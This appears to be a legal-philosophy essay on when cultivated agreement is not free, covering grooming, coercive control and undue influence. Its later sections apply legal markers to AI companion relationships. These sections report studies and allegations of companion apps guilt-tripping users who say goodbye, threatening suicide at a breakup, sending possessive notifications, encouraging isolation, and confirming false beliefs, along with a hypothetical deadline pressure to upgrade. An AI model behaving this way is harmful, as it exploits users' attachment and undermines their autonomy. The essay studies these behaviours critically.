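Social expectations raise the same problem on a larger scale. Some theorists have argued that women who absorb a male-dominated society's ideas about sex cannot consent to it. Rees and Ichikawa reject this. They agree with the philosopher Quill Kukla that full autonomy is an unhelpful standard, and that people can consent when their autonomy is somewhat compromised. That must be right, because no one is fully autonomous, so we could not use that standard to distinguish Stuart Gray, who told a girl she would die without him, from an ordinary husband.

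In 1991 another philosopher, John Christman, proposed a way to stop the regress. On his account, a desire is a person's own, roughly, if she would not have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to it. She need not have chosen her values. This test gives the right answer about the drug, but a successful groomer also shapes what his victim thinks of the process. At 17, the girl in *Gray* might well have been grateful for his teaching. Christman also requires that nothing has impaired the person's ability to reflect, and a court applying that condition has to look beyond her own approval.

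The second premise therefore needs to be weakened to say that some kinds of influence, though not most, prevent a choice from being a person's own. A legal rule then needs markers, observable features that give a court reason not to take agreement at face value, and "she was influenced" is far too broad to be one.

### When cultivation takes away freedom

Suppose a man spends three years courting a woman. He reads the books she likes, is patient with her difficult father and moves to her town. By the end she wants to marry him, as he had hoped and planned. He has cultivated her agreement for his own benefit over a long time, yet nobody would deny that she has consented to the marriage. The third premise is therefore false as it stands.

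The courtship differs from grooming in several ways. If she refuses, she loses only him. Her friends can tell her what they think of him. He has also shown her a mostly true picture of himself.

The clearest of these differences is the harm a person risks by refusing. *Telling the wrong stories* (Palmer and Wiener, 2021) discusses a survivor, Louise, whose partner raped her early in their relationship after she told him to leave. After that, a warning not to make him "come and get you" was enough to make her submit. Palmer and Wiener explain that the first attack made every later threat credible. They use Palmer's term "chronic sexual violation" for a pattern of rape, unwanted touching, denial of privacy and other behaviour that wears down a person's sexual autonomy. *Complicated consent*, from the Australian university RMIT, describes research in which survivors often spoke of reluctantly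 agreeing to sex to placate a partner.

*Coercive Control and Rough Sex* (2022) proposes a strong legal presumption that sex within a coercively controlling relationship is not consensual. That presumption would suit a case like Louise's better than one in which a man controls his wife's spending but has always accepted her refusals of sex. A defendant should therefore be able to rebut it with evidence of that kind.

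Isolation takes away freedom differently, by removing the people who could help someone reconsider. An adviser told Wiener that some women blame themselves for being raped because it gives them back a sense of control. If a woman thinks she was raped because of something she did, she can avoid doing it again. Her compliance then feels like her own plan. A friend might tell her that she was not to blame, but she may no longer have a friend to ask.

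Deception about the cultivator himself is a less useful marker, because some people would be put off by even harmless calculation, such as learning that a boyfriend had taken up cooking to impress them. The marker does distinguish the suitor from Gray. The woman would probably laugh if the suitor described his whole campaign to her, but Gray would have lost his influence if he had explained his methods.

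A more defensible third premise is that cultivation takes away freedom if it makes a person afraid of the consequences of refusing, or cuts her off from the people and information she would need to reconsider. The conclusion then applies to *Gray* and to Stark's clients, but not to the suitor. It remains open whether loss of freedom explains these cases best, since there are at least two rival explanations.

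### Lost freedom

In *The Distinctiveness of Domestic Abuse*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros (2005) bases his account of domestic abuse on freedom, as Stark does. Such accounts depend on what freedom is.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has an especially demanding view of freedom. He thinks that a person who can choose without interference only because someone else allows it is not truly free (discussed in Horder 2021, *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty*). A wife whose husband lets her see her friends, but could stop her whenever he liked, is unfree even if he never does. The idea fits the husband who put a towel on the table for six years without using violence again.

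Pettit's theory also fits many harmless relationships. An elderly man may depend on his daughter's goodwill for his meals, and a parent at home with a baby may depend on a partner's wages. If such dependence invalidated consent, neither could agree to anything with the person they rely on. The theory gives a good reason to limit some people's power over others, but it is a poor test of whether a particular agreement was valid.

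Palmer offers a test that is easier to apply. She would replace consent in sexual offences law with "freedom to negotiate", which requires that everyone involved can negotiate whether sexual activity happens and what it consists of, for as long as it lasts. A court would look at the context and would not require any particular words. It would decide whether the woman could have changed what happened, without having to decide whether her desires were authentic. Louise plainly could not have changed it. The test works less well if a man has persuaded his wife that a good wife never refuses, because he might have stopped if she had asked, but it never occurred to her that she was allowed to ask.

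Loss of freedom can be limited to one relationship. A woman who is afraid to refuse her husband may have no difficulty refusing his brother, and if she sells the brother her car, there is no reason to doubt the sale. The loss can also affect her dealings with people who did nothing to cause it, as in *Adalat*.

### Profiting from one's own wrong

In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit under his grandfather's will, because he had murdered his grandfather to get the inheritance. The grandfather had made the will properly, but the court relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

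The same principle could apply to cultivated agreement. A man who wrongfully brings about a woman's agreement may not rely on it, however genuine it was, though other people still could. Suppose he persuades her to sell a painting cheaply to a stranger and give him the money. The stranger, who knows nothing of this, keeps the painting, but the man has to return the money. Civil courts already treat gifts and sales in much the same way. This approach also avoids making any claim about the woman's mind.

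But this reasoning requires a wrong that can be identified without mentioning the agreement. Otherwise it is circular, because cultivating the agreement is wrong only if the agreement is defective, and the agreement is defective only because cultivating it was wrong. Gray's case meets the requirement because he abused and terrified a child. The case of a man who was only attentive and generous does not, because he has done nothing that a court could hold against him.

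The principle also fits sexual offences badly. It would make a groomed girl's agreement effective for any man who had not groomed her himself, although she might be no freer with him. English law already protects a man who reasonably believes that she consents. If the rule accepted her consent as real but stopped the groomer from relying on it, the prosecution could not prove rape, because rape requires that she did not consent.

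### Exploiting a valid agreement

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even if both agree and both gain. For example, a driver stuck in snow at night may accept an extortionate price for a tow. She knows the price and is better off than if nobody had come, but the tow truck driver has still treated her unfairly. On this view, cultivated agreement can be valid, and the wrong is in how the cultivator uses his advantage.

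Rees and Ichikawa reach a similar conclusion about sex, using two invented cases based on real ones. In the first, Lily, who is 15, has a relationship with Kyle, who is 22. She is enthusiastic and finds times when her parents will be out so that he can visit. In the other case, Gregory, a professor in his forties, notices that a 20-year-old student is infatuated with him. He encourages her with personal messages and innuendo, and "accidentally" admits that he is attracted to her. She kisses him, and they have a secret affair. Rees and Ichikawa think that Lily and the student both consented, but that Kyle and Gregory still seriously wronged them.

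They are surer of this than of what explains it, but they suggest several explanations. A sexual relationship may involve a pretence of equality that hides one person's disadvantages. Intimacy creates duties of care, and teachers and adults already owe special duties to students and children. A person may also wrong someone by engineering circumstances that he has excellent reason to think she will later regret, and be right to regret. Ward (2020), in *Agency, Responsibility, and the Limits of Sexual Consent*, likewise finds consent too narrow a basis for responsibility and treats the value of sexual agency as more fundamental.

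The suggestion about regret is the most relevant to cultivation, because it places the fault in the engineering itself. But it depends on the student "correctly" regretting the affair, and people regret marriages, careers and tattoos without anyone having wronged them. To say that her regret is correct, we already need an account of what was wrong with the affair, and Gregory's duties as her teacher explain that better than her regret does.

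This approach suits laws under which agreement makes no difference. Rees and Ichikawa point out that under Canada's Criminal Code, a child's consent to sex is no defence if she is under 16. The Code does not deem her incapable of consenting, so the rule is compatible with her having consented. English position-of-trust offences work in much the same way.

Exploitation is much too mild a description of *Gray*, though, because it implies that the complainant validly agreed to an unfair arrangement, which would misdescribe the case. Lost freedom explains *Gray* better, while exploitation better explains Gregory's affair with a student who could have said no. Different kinds of cultivated agreement can therefore have different explanations.

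### Hard cases

A violin teacher might take on an 18-year-old pupil and spend six years shaping her taste, her ambitions and her trust in him. At 24 she gladly agrees to play in his quartet for very little money. If she could join another ensemble and keep his good opinion, she is free to refuse, and the low pay is at most exploitation. We have more reason to doubt her agreement if he decides who gets work in a small musical world, even if he is very fond of her.

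The case would be different again if the teacher wanted sex. Rees and Ichikawa discuss the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's view that a student's longing for a teacher's knowledge can turn into a misplaced desire for the teacher. A teacher who lets this become sexual has failed at teaching. That criticism applies even if the student could easily refuse, so it supports a professional ban but not a charge of rape.

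A harder case is a woman raised in a strict faith who, at 20, happily marries a man her parents approve of. Her parents have shaped her beliefs for longer and more thoroughly than Gray shaped his victim's. If the force of consent depended only on how a person's wishes were formed, hers would have less force than that of the complainant in *Gray*. The principle about profiting from a wrong does not apply to her husband, who had no part in her upbringing.

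Whether she agrees freely depends on what she would face if she refused him. She is free if her parents would only be disappointed, but there is real reason to doubt it if her family and congregation would never speak to her again, even if everyone loves her and means well. This result is uncomfortable because outsiders usually leave such communities alone. But it doesn't mean a court should annul her marriage against her wishes. The state can do more for her freedom by making sure she would have money and somewhere to live if she left.

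A person may still endorse the relationship years later. Rees and Ichikawa argue that people have "first-person authority" about some aspects of their own experience, meaning that they can judge them better than others can. On their view, a woman has this authority when she says that she consented or that someone sexually wronged her, but not when she says that nobody wronged her. To show that a person can have authority when affirming something but not when denying it, they note that someone who believes she is alive is almost certainly right, while someone who believes she is dead is not.

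On this account, the woman in *Taylor* who said at 42 that sex with her teacher was "all consensual" was probably right, although he had wronged her. The Court of Appeal allowed a jury to find otherwise. Rees and Ichikawa's case is strong on what she wanted and said, but weaker on whether she was free, because that depends partly on what the teacher would have done had she refused, and he may have known that better than she did. Rees and Ichikawa accept that a deceiver may know more than the person he deceives, but doubt that third parties could know better than both. A jury that has read years of a defendant's messages, as in *Gray*, is better placed than most third parties.

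Later endorsement is better evidence if the woman has since lived independently, with friends who disagree with her and no reason to fear him. Even then, it cannot make up for freedom she lacked at the time. Regret is equally inconclusive. Research cited by Rees and Ichikawa found that adults differ widely in how they view their adolescent relationships with much older people. A 1986 survey found that female graduate students who had had sexual contact with their educators judged it more negatively in retrospect.

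A cultivator may also have meant well. Suppose a man takes in his widowed sister after a breakdown. He tells her that her friends exhaust her, turns them away and manages her money. He enjoys her company and her cooking, and sincerely thinks this life is best for her. Five years later she agrees to sell her flat and spend the proceeds on his house. His sincerity makes him much less to blame, but it has no bearing on whether she could refuse. A court could fairly return her money, as one did with Dennis Pritler's gift, but a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify.

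### The objection that the argument takes choices away from victims

When an abused woman asks a judge to lift a civil protection order against her partner, the judge has to decide whether the request is really her own. In *Analyzing the Impact of Coercion on Domestic Violence Victims*, the American law professor Tamara Kuennen (2007) agrees that courts should consider coercion, but notes that scholars mean different things by the word and that an abuser's influence on a particular decision is hard to measure. She criticises many judges for responding reflexively, and proposes a narrower idea of coercion that takes account of the victim's will.

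Her objection is especially strong because the laws behind these orders are meant to restore victims' autonomy. A judge who refuses to lift an order, believing the woman cannot know her own mind, replaces her partner's control over her decisions with the court's. In *"No-Drop" Civil Protection Orders* (2007), Kuennen adds that deferring to the woman may also protect her better from future assault. She makes an exception if ending the order would endanger a child.

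Other feminist critics complain that the law expects a victim to leave at once, although many women love their partners and want only the abuse to stop. Under the original third premise, a court could dismiss that love as something the abuser cultivated. Under the narrower premise it could not, because a woman can love a man and still be free to refuse him.

Rees and Ichikawa use the term "agential demotion" for treating someone who can consent as if she could not. They worry most about survivors who do this to themselves. If sexual wrongs always involve a lack of consent, a woman who remembers agreeing must either deny that the man wronged her or conclude that she was incapable of deciding. The second conclusion may lead her to distrust her own desires and leave decisions to other people.

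They also ask what more Lily could have done to consent. They see no plausible answer, and infer that anyone who denies that she consented must think her incapable of consenting. They argue that it doesn't help to say she can consent to sex with boys her own age but not with men of 22. Her competence would then stop exactly where other people start to disapprove, so its limits could not explain their disapproval.

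It is a mistake, however, to infer "she was incapable" from "she did not consent". A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is perfectly competent, and the robber, not he, should have acted differently. Rees and Ichikawa accept that coercion makes consent invalid, and say only that Lily and the student were not coerced. Saying that Gray's victim was not free therefore casts no doubt on her intelligence or maturity. Rees and Ichikawa are right that when someone was neither afraid nor isolated, it is better to accept her consent and condemn what the other person did.

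A law can also restrain the stronger person without declaring the weaker one incompetent. A university can forbid professors to sleep with their students while accepting that the students are able to consent, and a position-of-trust offence punishes only the teacher. Such rules avoid the insult that Rees and Ichikawa describe, but only partly answer Kuennen's objection. A protection order already restrains only the abuser and need not imply anything about the woman's competence, but it still goes against her wishes if she wants him home.

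How much she loses depends on the rule. If a court returns her gift, she can give it again, but an order forbidding contact may end her marriage. The more a rule takes from her, the stronger the evidence of fear or isolation should be before a court applies it against her wishes. A judge could also hear her alone, after she has spent time away from him, and ask what she expects to happen if the order stays in place.

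## Which legal markers fit relationships between people and AI systems

A court deciding whether a woman was free to refuse her husband usually has to rely on the couple's memories. A relationship with an AI companion can leave a complete written record, with the date and time of every message. A reader could use that record to find out who first suggested an agreement, what messages came before it and how often the user had already said no.

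The table takes nine markers from the law and research on grooming, coercive control and undue influence, and applies each to an AI relationship that has lasted for months or years.

| Marker | Where it comes from | In an AI relationship | What logs could show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern | Coercive control offences | The same kind of pressure recurs for months | Dates and frequency of similar messages | Any daily habit, such as a language lesson |
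| Isolation | Scottish and New South Wales offences; grooming cases | Messages run down friends or family | Remarks about named people, and what the user did next | Comfort after a quarrel; a user who was already alone |
| Induced dependence | Scottish offence; *Ali and Ashraf* | The user cannot settle a mood or decision without the companion | Rising use, distress during outages, requests for permission | A disabled user who relies on it for daily tasks |
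| Monitoring | Scottish and New South Wales offences | The app tracks the user and sends messages about where she is | Permissions, location requests, messages that follow them | Memory or navigation that she switched on |
| Obstruction of leaving | Stark's account of entrapment | Guilt or bait after a goodbye; a difficult cancellation | Replies to farewells, steps needed to delete an account | A friendly "see you soon" |
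| Gradual escalation | Research on grooming | Small requests lead to larger ones | Order of the requests, and who made each one | Trust that grows with time |
| Inequality of knowledge or power | Position-of-trust offences; unconscionable conduct | The company knows the user's weak points, and she knows little about its system | Stored profiles, the company's own tests | Every bank, doctor and search engine |
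| Benefit to the influencer | Undue influence | The company gains money or data | Sales messages, and what the user had just said | Every paid service |
| Transaction that calls for explanation | *Etridge* | A payment or permission that ordinary motives cannot explain | Terms, price and the preceding conversation | An expensive hobby that she can afford |

The legal scholars McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, make the fullest comparison between chatbots and human abusers. They call abuse "chatbot-driven" when the chatbot starts the harmful behaviour with little prompting. Their examples include intense early affection (love-bombing), encouragement to withdraw from friends and family, and emotional pressure when a user tries to leave. They say such behaviour would be a red flag between people, and resembles grooming when the user is a child.

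The resemblance is real, but it does not establish that any user's agreement was distorted. To establish that, someone would have to show that the behaviour changed what the user believed, whom she was attached to or what alternatives she had, and that she agreed because of the change. A message can sound like one from an abusive husband without affecting the person who reads it, and some of the research below suggests that a perfectly polite assistant can change a person's life a good deal.

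### Saying goodbye

The most direct evidence about any of the nine markers concerns leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o, a language model, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for going, offered a reason to stay or described physically holding the user back.

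In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative by this measure. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. McGlynn and colleagues report 37% across all six apps, but including Flourish lowers the rate to about 31%.

The result for Flourish is more informative than the average because it shows that companion software need not behave this way. It does not prove that the other five companies chose the behaviour, since a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without anybody asking for them. Every conversation in the test was new and only four exchanges long, so the test shows how these apps behaved by default in 2025, but not whether the pressure grows as a relationship lengthens.

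De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. A needy reply ("Please don't leave, I need you!") kept people for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving.

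So the replies do keep people talking after they have said they intend to leave, but not for long. People could end the conversation at any time by pressing a button on the screen, and they lost nothing by doing so. A host does much the same by telling one last story when guests are at the door. Stark's clients could not leave because of the consequences they would face, and the experiment did not test anything of that kind.

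*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and on parts of the chat histories of 13 of them. One woman's companion insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up, it sent messages threatening suicide. She ended the relationship anyway, but said it had scared her a lot. Another user tried to give up his companions but went back because their moving faces made them seem alive.

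The study cannot show how common this is, because it covered only sixteen people, most of whom the researchers found through online communities. Another user had created the first woman's companion, basing it on a mentally ill character in a novel she had not read. Someone who knew the book and wanted the drama might have had a log of the same messages. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would have to check who wrote the character and whether the user had asked for it to stop.

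In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. Nobody moves away or dies, so the user has to end the relationship, and some users feel guilty because they think deleting the account will destroy someone who depends on them. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, users can feel trapped even when the app sends no manipulative messages.

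Guilt of that kind is painful but hard to treat as a threat, because a user who deletes a companion usually loses only the companion. The marker is stronger if she would also lose something else, such as years of diaries, photographs or money she has already paid. Clare Huntington, a family law professor, proposes in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that regulators ask whether a system's design makes exit possible. This question is useful partly because an investigator can answer it by trying to leave.

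### Whether the design causes dependence

Researchers can't randomly assign women to controlling or considerate husbands, but they can do something similar with chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal, in measured steps. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while a comparison group of 1,506 had a single conversation.

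The warm versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and more eager to have an AI companion in future. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A month with a warm version had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, which works out at about 25% of people with warm models and 21% with cold ones.

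This trial is good evidence that design affects attachment, but weak evidence about any one user. On those figures, about five in six of the people who showed the pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was larger when the conversations were also about emotional matters, at one extra case for every 11 people, but warmth and subject matter together would still account for only about a third of the cases. A user who had to prove that a companion's design probably caused her dependence could not do so with this trial alone.

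A court can set a gift aside for undue influence even if the recipient never set out to win the giver's trust, as in Dennis Pritler's case. This makes undue influence easier to apply to AI relationships than an offence that requires an intention to control.

Dependence can also be innocent. A blind man who uses an assistant to read his post may be unable to manage without it, but it gives him more freedom. Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful only if people are worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, heavy reliance is not a harm in itself.

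### Isolation with and without hostile messages

Some companions have sent messages that a jealous partner might send. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead. When another participant said she was afraid of staying single, her companion replied that she would meet many people, "and you have me". But it encouraged her when she later said she would like to go out and talk to people, so someone who searched her log only for possessive messages would get a false picture.

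The most serious claims about isolation concern Adam Raine, an American high school student who took his own life. His parents have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Columbia University, they allege that ChatGPT's emotionally responsive design, built to maximise engagement, encouraged a dependence that ended in his death. McGlynn and colleagues state as fact that the chatbot encouraged him to withdraw from his friends and family, but this is an allegation. If proved, such messages would be far closer to the conduct in coercive control cases than a clingy goodbye is. A court would still have to decide what effect they had on him.

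A person can also see less of other people without receiving any hostile messages. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 services. The two-week group became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended.

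The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. Even so, it is striking because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some wrote afterwards that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent using ChatGPT.

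The isolation marker exists because abusers drive other people away. Fewer mentions of friends in a log are poor evidence of abuse, because a user may need friends less without having been turned against them. Remarks by the AI system against particular people are much better evidence, especially if the user then stopped seeing them. Other people's disapproval of the relationship can also isolate a user. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 2.1% of posts described damage to relationships with family and friends, including distressing interventions by relatives.

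AI companions can also help lonely people. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites several studies in which users felt less isolated, especially those with few contacts or a lot of social anxiety. A housebound widow who talks to a companion all day may have had no one else to talk to, but her log would look much like that of a woman whose companion had displaced her friends.

The findings vary with how long people use these systems. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a companion can reduce loneliness for a while, particularly when users feel heard, but also cites research suggesting that continued use can deepen their disconnection from other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people that compared daily chats with daily word games. The trial found no overall effect on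 loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chats.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have led them to chat more.

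*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing over about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 answered the second survey, and it did not assign anyone to use a companion or go without. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that people who get used to a flattering adviser may find that talking to friends takes more effort, which is one way companionship could reduce contact with people. The evidence on companions is mixed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes, and no court could presume from it that a companion had isolated a particular user.

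### Markers that fit almost every service

Repetition is the easiest marker to find in a log and one of the least useful. Software repeats itself by design, so a daily reminder to practise Spanish can be as regular as a controlling husband's demands. Repetition matters only once other evidence shows that the repeated behaviour is a form of pressure.

Escalation has a similar weakness. Chen and Hiniker found AI companions that moved relationships forward unprompted, including one that added a proposal of sorts to a playground outing and another that turned an essay into a hint of romance. Couples do this too. McGlynn and colleagues also count love-bombing as a warning sign, citing a legal complaint that Replika sends very intimate messages early on to hook users. If both a slow build-up and a fast start are suspicious, few relationships will look innocent. It is better to ask who took each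 step, and a log is more reliable evidence of that than two people's memories.

Monitoring means something different when software does it. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) observes that a partner who wants to know someone's location seldom calls it control and speaks instead of love, worry or protection. He can punish her for what he learns. A companion app may collect far more than he could, but its user often wants it to remember her birthday and her sister's name. Memory alone may matter less than people expect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and this made little difference to most outcomes. The comparison with an abusive partner becomes reasonable when the app uses the information to pressure her, as with the notifications to the woman visiting her boyfriend.

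All of these relationships are unequal. A company can compare thousands of farewell messages and learn which ones keep people talking, while each user sees only her own. But inequality alone doesn't make a relationship suspect. A bank also knows more than its customers, and that doesn't make every overdraft suspect.

The same is true of benefit to the influencer, because any company that sells subscriptions gains when people subscribe. Many users understand this. *My Boyfriend is AI* found worries about emotional manipulation by companies in 2.3% of the posts it analysed, and one user defended her AI partner by saying she had deliberately chosen something better than the men she might otherwise have met.

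A hidden benefit is a much better marker. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues that companies should not be allowed to put undisclosed advertising into companion conversations, because the user takes a sales pitch for part of a personal exchange. If a companion recommends a brand of sleeping tablet and the tablet's maker has paid for the recommendation, the user's agreement to buy it rests on a mistake about why she received the advice. An investigator could prove the payment from the company's contracts without judging anyone's feelings.

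The requirement that a transaction call for explanation fits AI relationships best, because a court applies it to the transaction itself. Figueroa mentions a press report of a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. A judge can ask whether ordinary motives explain such a sum without first deciding whether a chatbot can groom anyone. The answer would depend on the husband's income and on whether he had spent as much on other hobbies, such as golf.

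### From warning signs to actual distortion

Warning signs in a conversation log, however many, do not establish whether the user's agreement was distorted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) assessed the two separately in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations with the potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depended on their values. They then looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or wrote that a message drafted by the AI "wasn't me".

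The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions that the user regretted or disowned appeared in 0.018%. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgement. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000.

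The true rate of distortion is probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a relationship that developed over a year. This is a serious gap for understanding cultivated agreement, because a user might seem independent in each conversation and still have changed a great deal between the first and the last.

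Two of its results are still useful for reading a long log. Signs of actual distortion were more common when users were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority over them. In the conversations most likely to create false beliefs, users usually looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. A groomer plans the escalation, but in these conversations the user often supplied the next step and the chatbot agreed.

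In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. A user's satisfaction at the time is therefore weak evidence that she was thinking freely, as is a groomed girl's description of a man as her boyfriend. But the user's satisfaction is not evidence of distortion either, since Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may simply like to defer to others.

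### Three agreements after fourteen months

Suppose Claire, who is 44, moves to a new city after a divorce and starts talking every evening to an AI companion called Theo. By the sixth month she asks Theo about most of her decisions, and she has written that she trusts it more than anyone she knows. In the fourteenth month she agrees to three things. She lets the company that runs Theo share her conversations with other businesses, after Theo sends her a message that this will help it understand her. She pays £1,900, more than half her savings, for a year of the most expensive plan. She authorises Theo to make payments of up to £2,000 each from her bank accounts without asking her first.

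Under *Etridge*, Claire would have to show both that she trusted the other party and that the agreement calls for explanation. Theo cannot own anything or be sued, so we assume here that a court treats her trust in Theo as trust in the company.

The logs would make the first step fairly easy, but trusting someone's sympathy is different from trusting their financial judgement. If Claire had only ever talked to Theo about the divorce, the company could argue that she never relied on it about money, but that argument would fail if she had asked it every month what she could afford and followed its answers.

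**Sharing her data.** Her consent would probably fail the second step. People agree to share data every day just to close a consent box, so a court would find nothing unusual to explain. Setting the agreement aside would not help her much either, because the other businesses would already have read her conversations.

Data protection law suits this agreement better. A company that relies on consent to use personal data needs that consent to be free, specific and informed. McGlynn and colleagues describe a High Court case about gambling companies that had used a man's data to encourage him to gamble more. The judge held that proof of consent must be "especially incontrovertible" when the use of the data compromises a person's autonomy and the consent came from compromised autonomy. Claire could argue that her consent came from the attachment the company wanted to study. In tests of three companion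 apps, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, a legal clinic at Sciences Po in Paris raised a similar doubt about relying on vulnerable users' consent to share intimate information.

The £1,900 price of Claire's plan does not by itself show whether the purchase needs explaining, because people on modest incomes spend that much on holidays and guitars. Spending more than half her savings is suspicious, but what happened just before she paid could matter more.

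Suppose the log shows that Claire said goodnight, and Theo replied that it would forget their first year together unless she upgraded by midnight. This would resemble what Stark called a coerced agreement, because the company would have made Claire pay to keep something she already had. She would have a good case for a refund, because a deadline of a few hours would have left her no time to think or ask anyone else.

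Suppose instead that the company had told her on the first day that free accounts keep messages for 12 months, and had reminded her twice. Suppose she had also compared the plans over two weeks and asked her brother what he thought. The price and her affection for Theo would be the same, but a court would probably let the purchase stand.

**Authority over her accounts.** This agreement most clearly calls for explanation. Many people let software pay their bills, and a court would see nothing odd in an authority limited to rent and electricity. The authority Claire gave covers any payment up to £2,000, including payments to the company that runs Theo. It exposes her to large losses and gives her little that a narrower permission would not.

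The company would then have to show that Claire had thought about it freely. A ticked box would not show this. A message from Theo explaining the risks would not be independent advice, just as the mother superior's views on generosity would not have been independent advice for Miss Allcard. Better evidence would be a conversation with someone at Claire's bank, a low limit that she raised only after several weeks, or a delay before the authority took effect. Without such evidence, a court could infer undue influence and set the authority aside. Claire could probably recover what Theo had paid to the company, but not what it had paid to a shop that knew nothing about the arrangement.

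An innocent explanation could still defeat her claim. Suppose Claire has a condition that makes typing painful, and she asked for broad authority in her second month, before she grew attached to Theo. Her logs would also contain that request, but a lawyer who searched them only for declarations of trust would miss it.

The company could also have asked Claire to confirm the larger agreements after two weeks without Theo. She might find the break much harder than the ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial did, since most of them were not in love with their assistant. If she reread the terms with her brother after the break and still wanted the plan, the company would have far better evidence of her free choice than her midnight messages to Theo.

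## Who would be liable: personal connection, fault and the company behind the system

Claire could ask a court to undo her agreement with the company that makes Theo, her AI companion, without proving that anyone meant to exploit her. It would be much harder to punish anyone for how Theo treated her. A criminal court needs a defendant, and a chatbot is not a legal person, so it can't be one. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when a chatbot entraps a child there is "no perpetrator to pursue". The company behind the chatbot is a legal person, so the dispute is mostly about whether it can be guilty of an existing offence or should face a new one.

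### Section 76 applied to a chatbot

McGlynn and colleagues apply each element of the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour to AI companions. They think the behaviour element fits quite well, because a companion can put repeated emotional pressure on a user who depends on it. They think the effect element can fit too, because government guidance lists social isolation, anxiety and depression as examples of a serious effect. They go too far in saying that chatbots have been shown to cause all of these through coercive control, because trials on loneliness have had mixed results. A distressed user might still be able to prove that a chatbot did this to her, but a contented user could not, for the same reason that Ben would probably escape conviction in England.

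The offence also requires a personal connection between the defendant and the victim. The only kind that could conceivably cover a chatbot is an "intimate personal relationship". McGlynn and colleagues think a court is unlikely to describe a chatbot relationship as personal or intimate, and that it would perhaps be inappropriate to do so.

A more basic obstacle is that Theo could not be prosecuted, even if a judge accepted that Claire's attachment to Theo was intimate. The defendant would be the company, with which Claire has no intimate relationship. Parliament could amend the definition to include chatbots, but their users would then have a protection that employees lack against a controlling manager and church members lack against a controlling minister.

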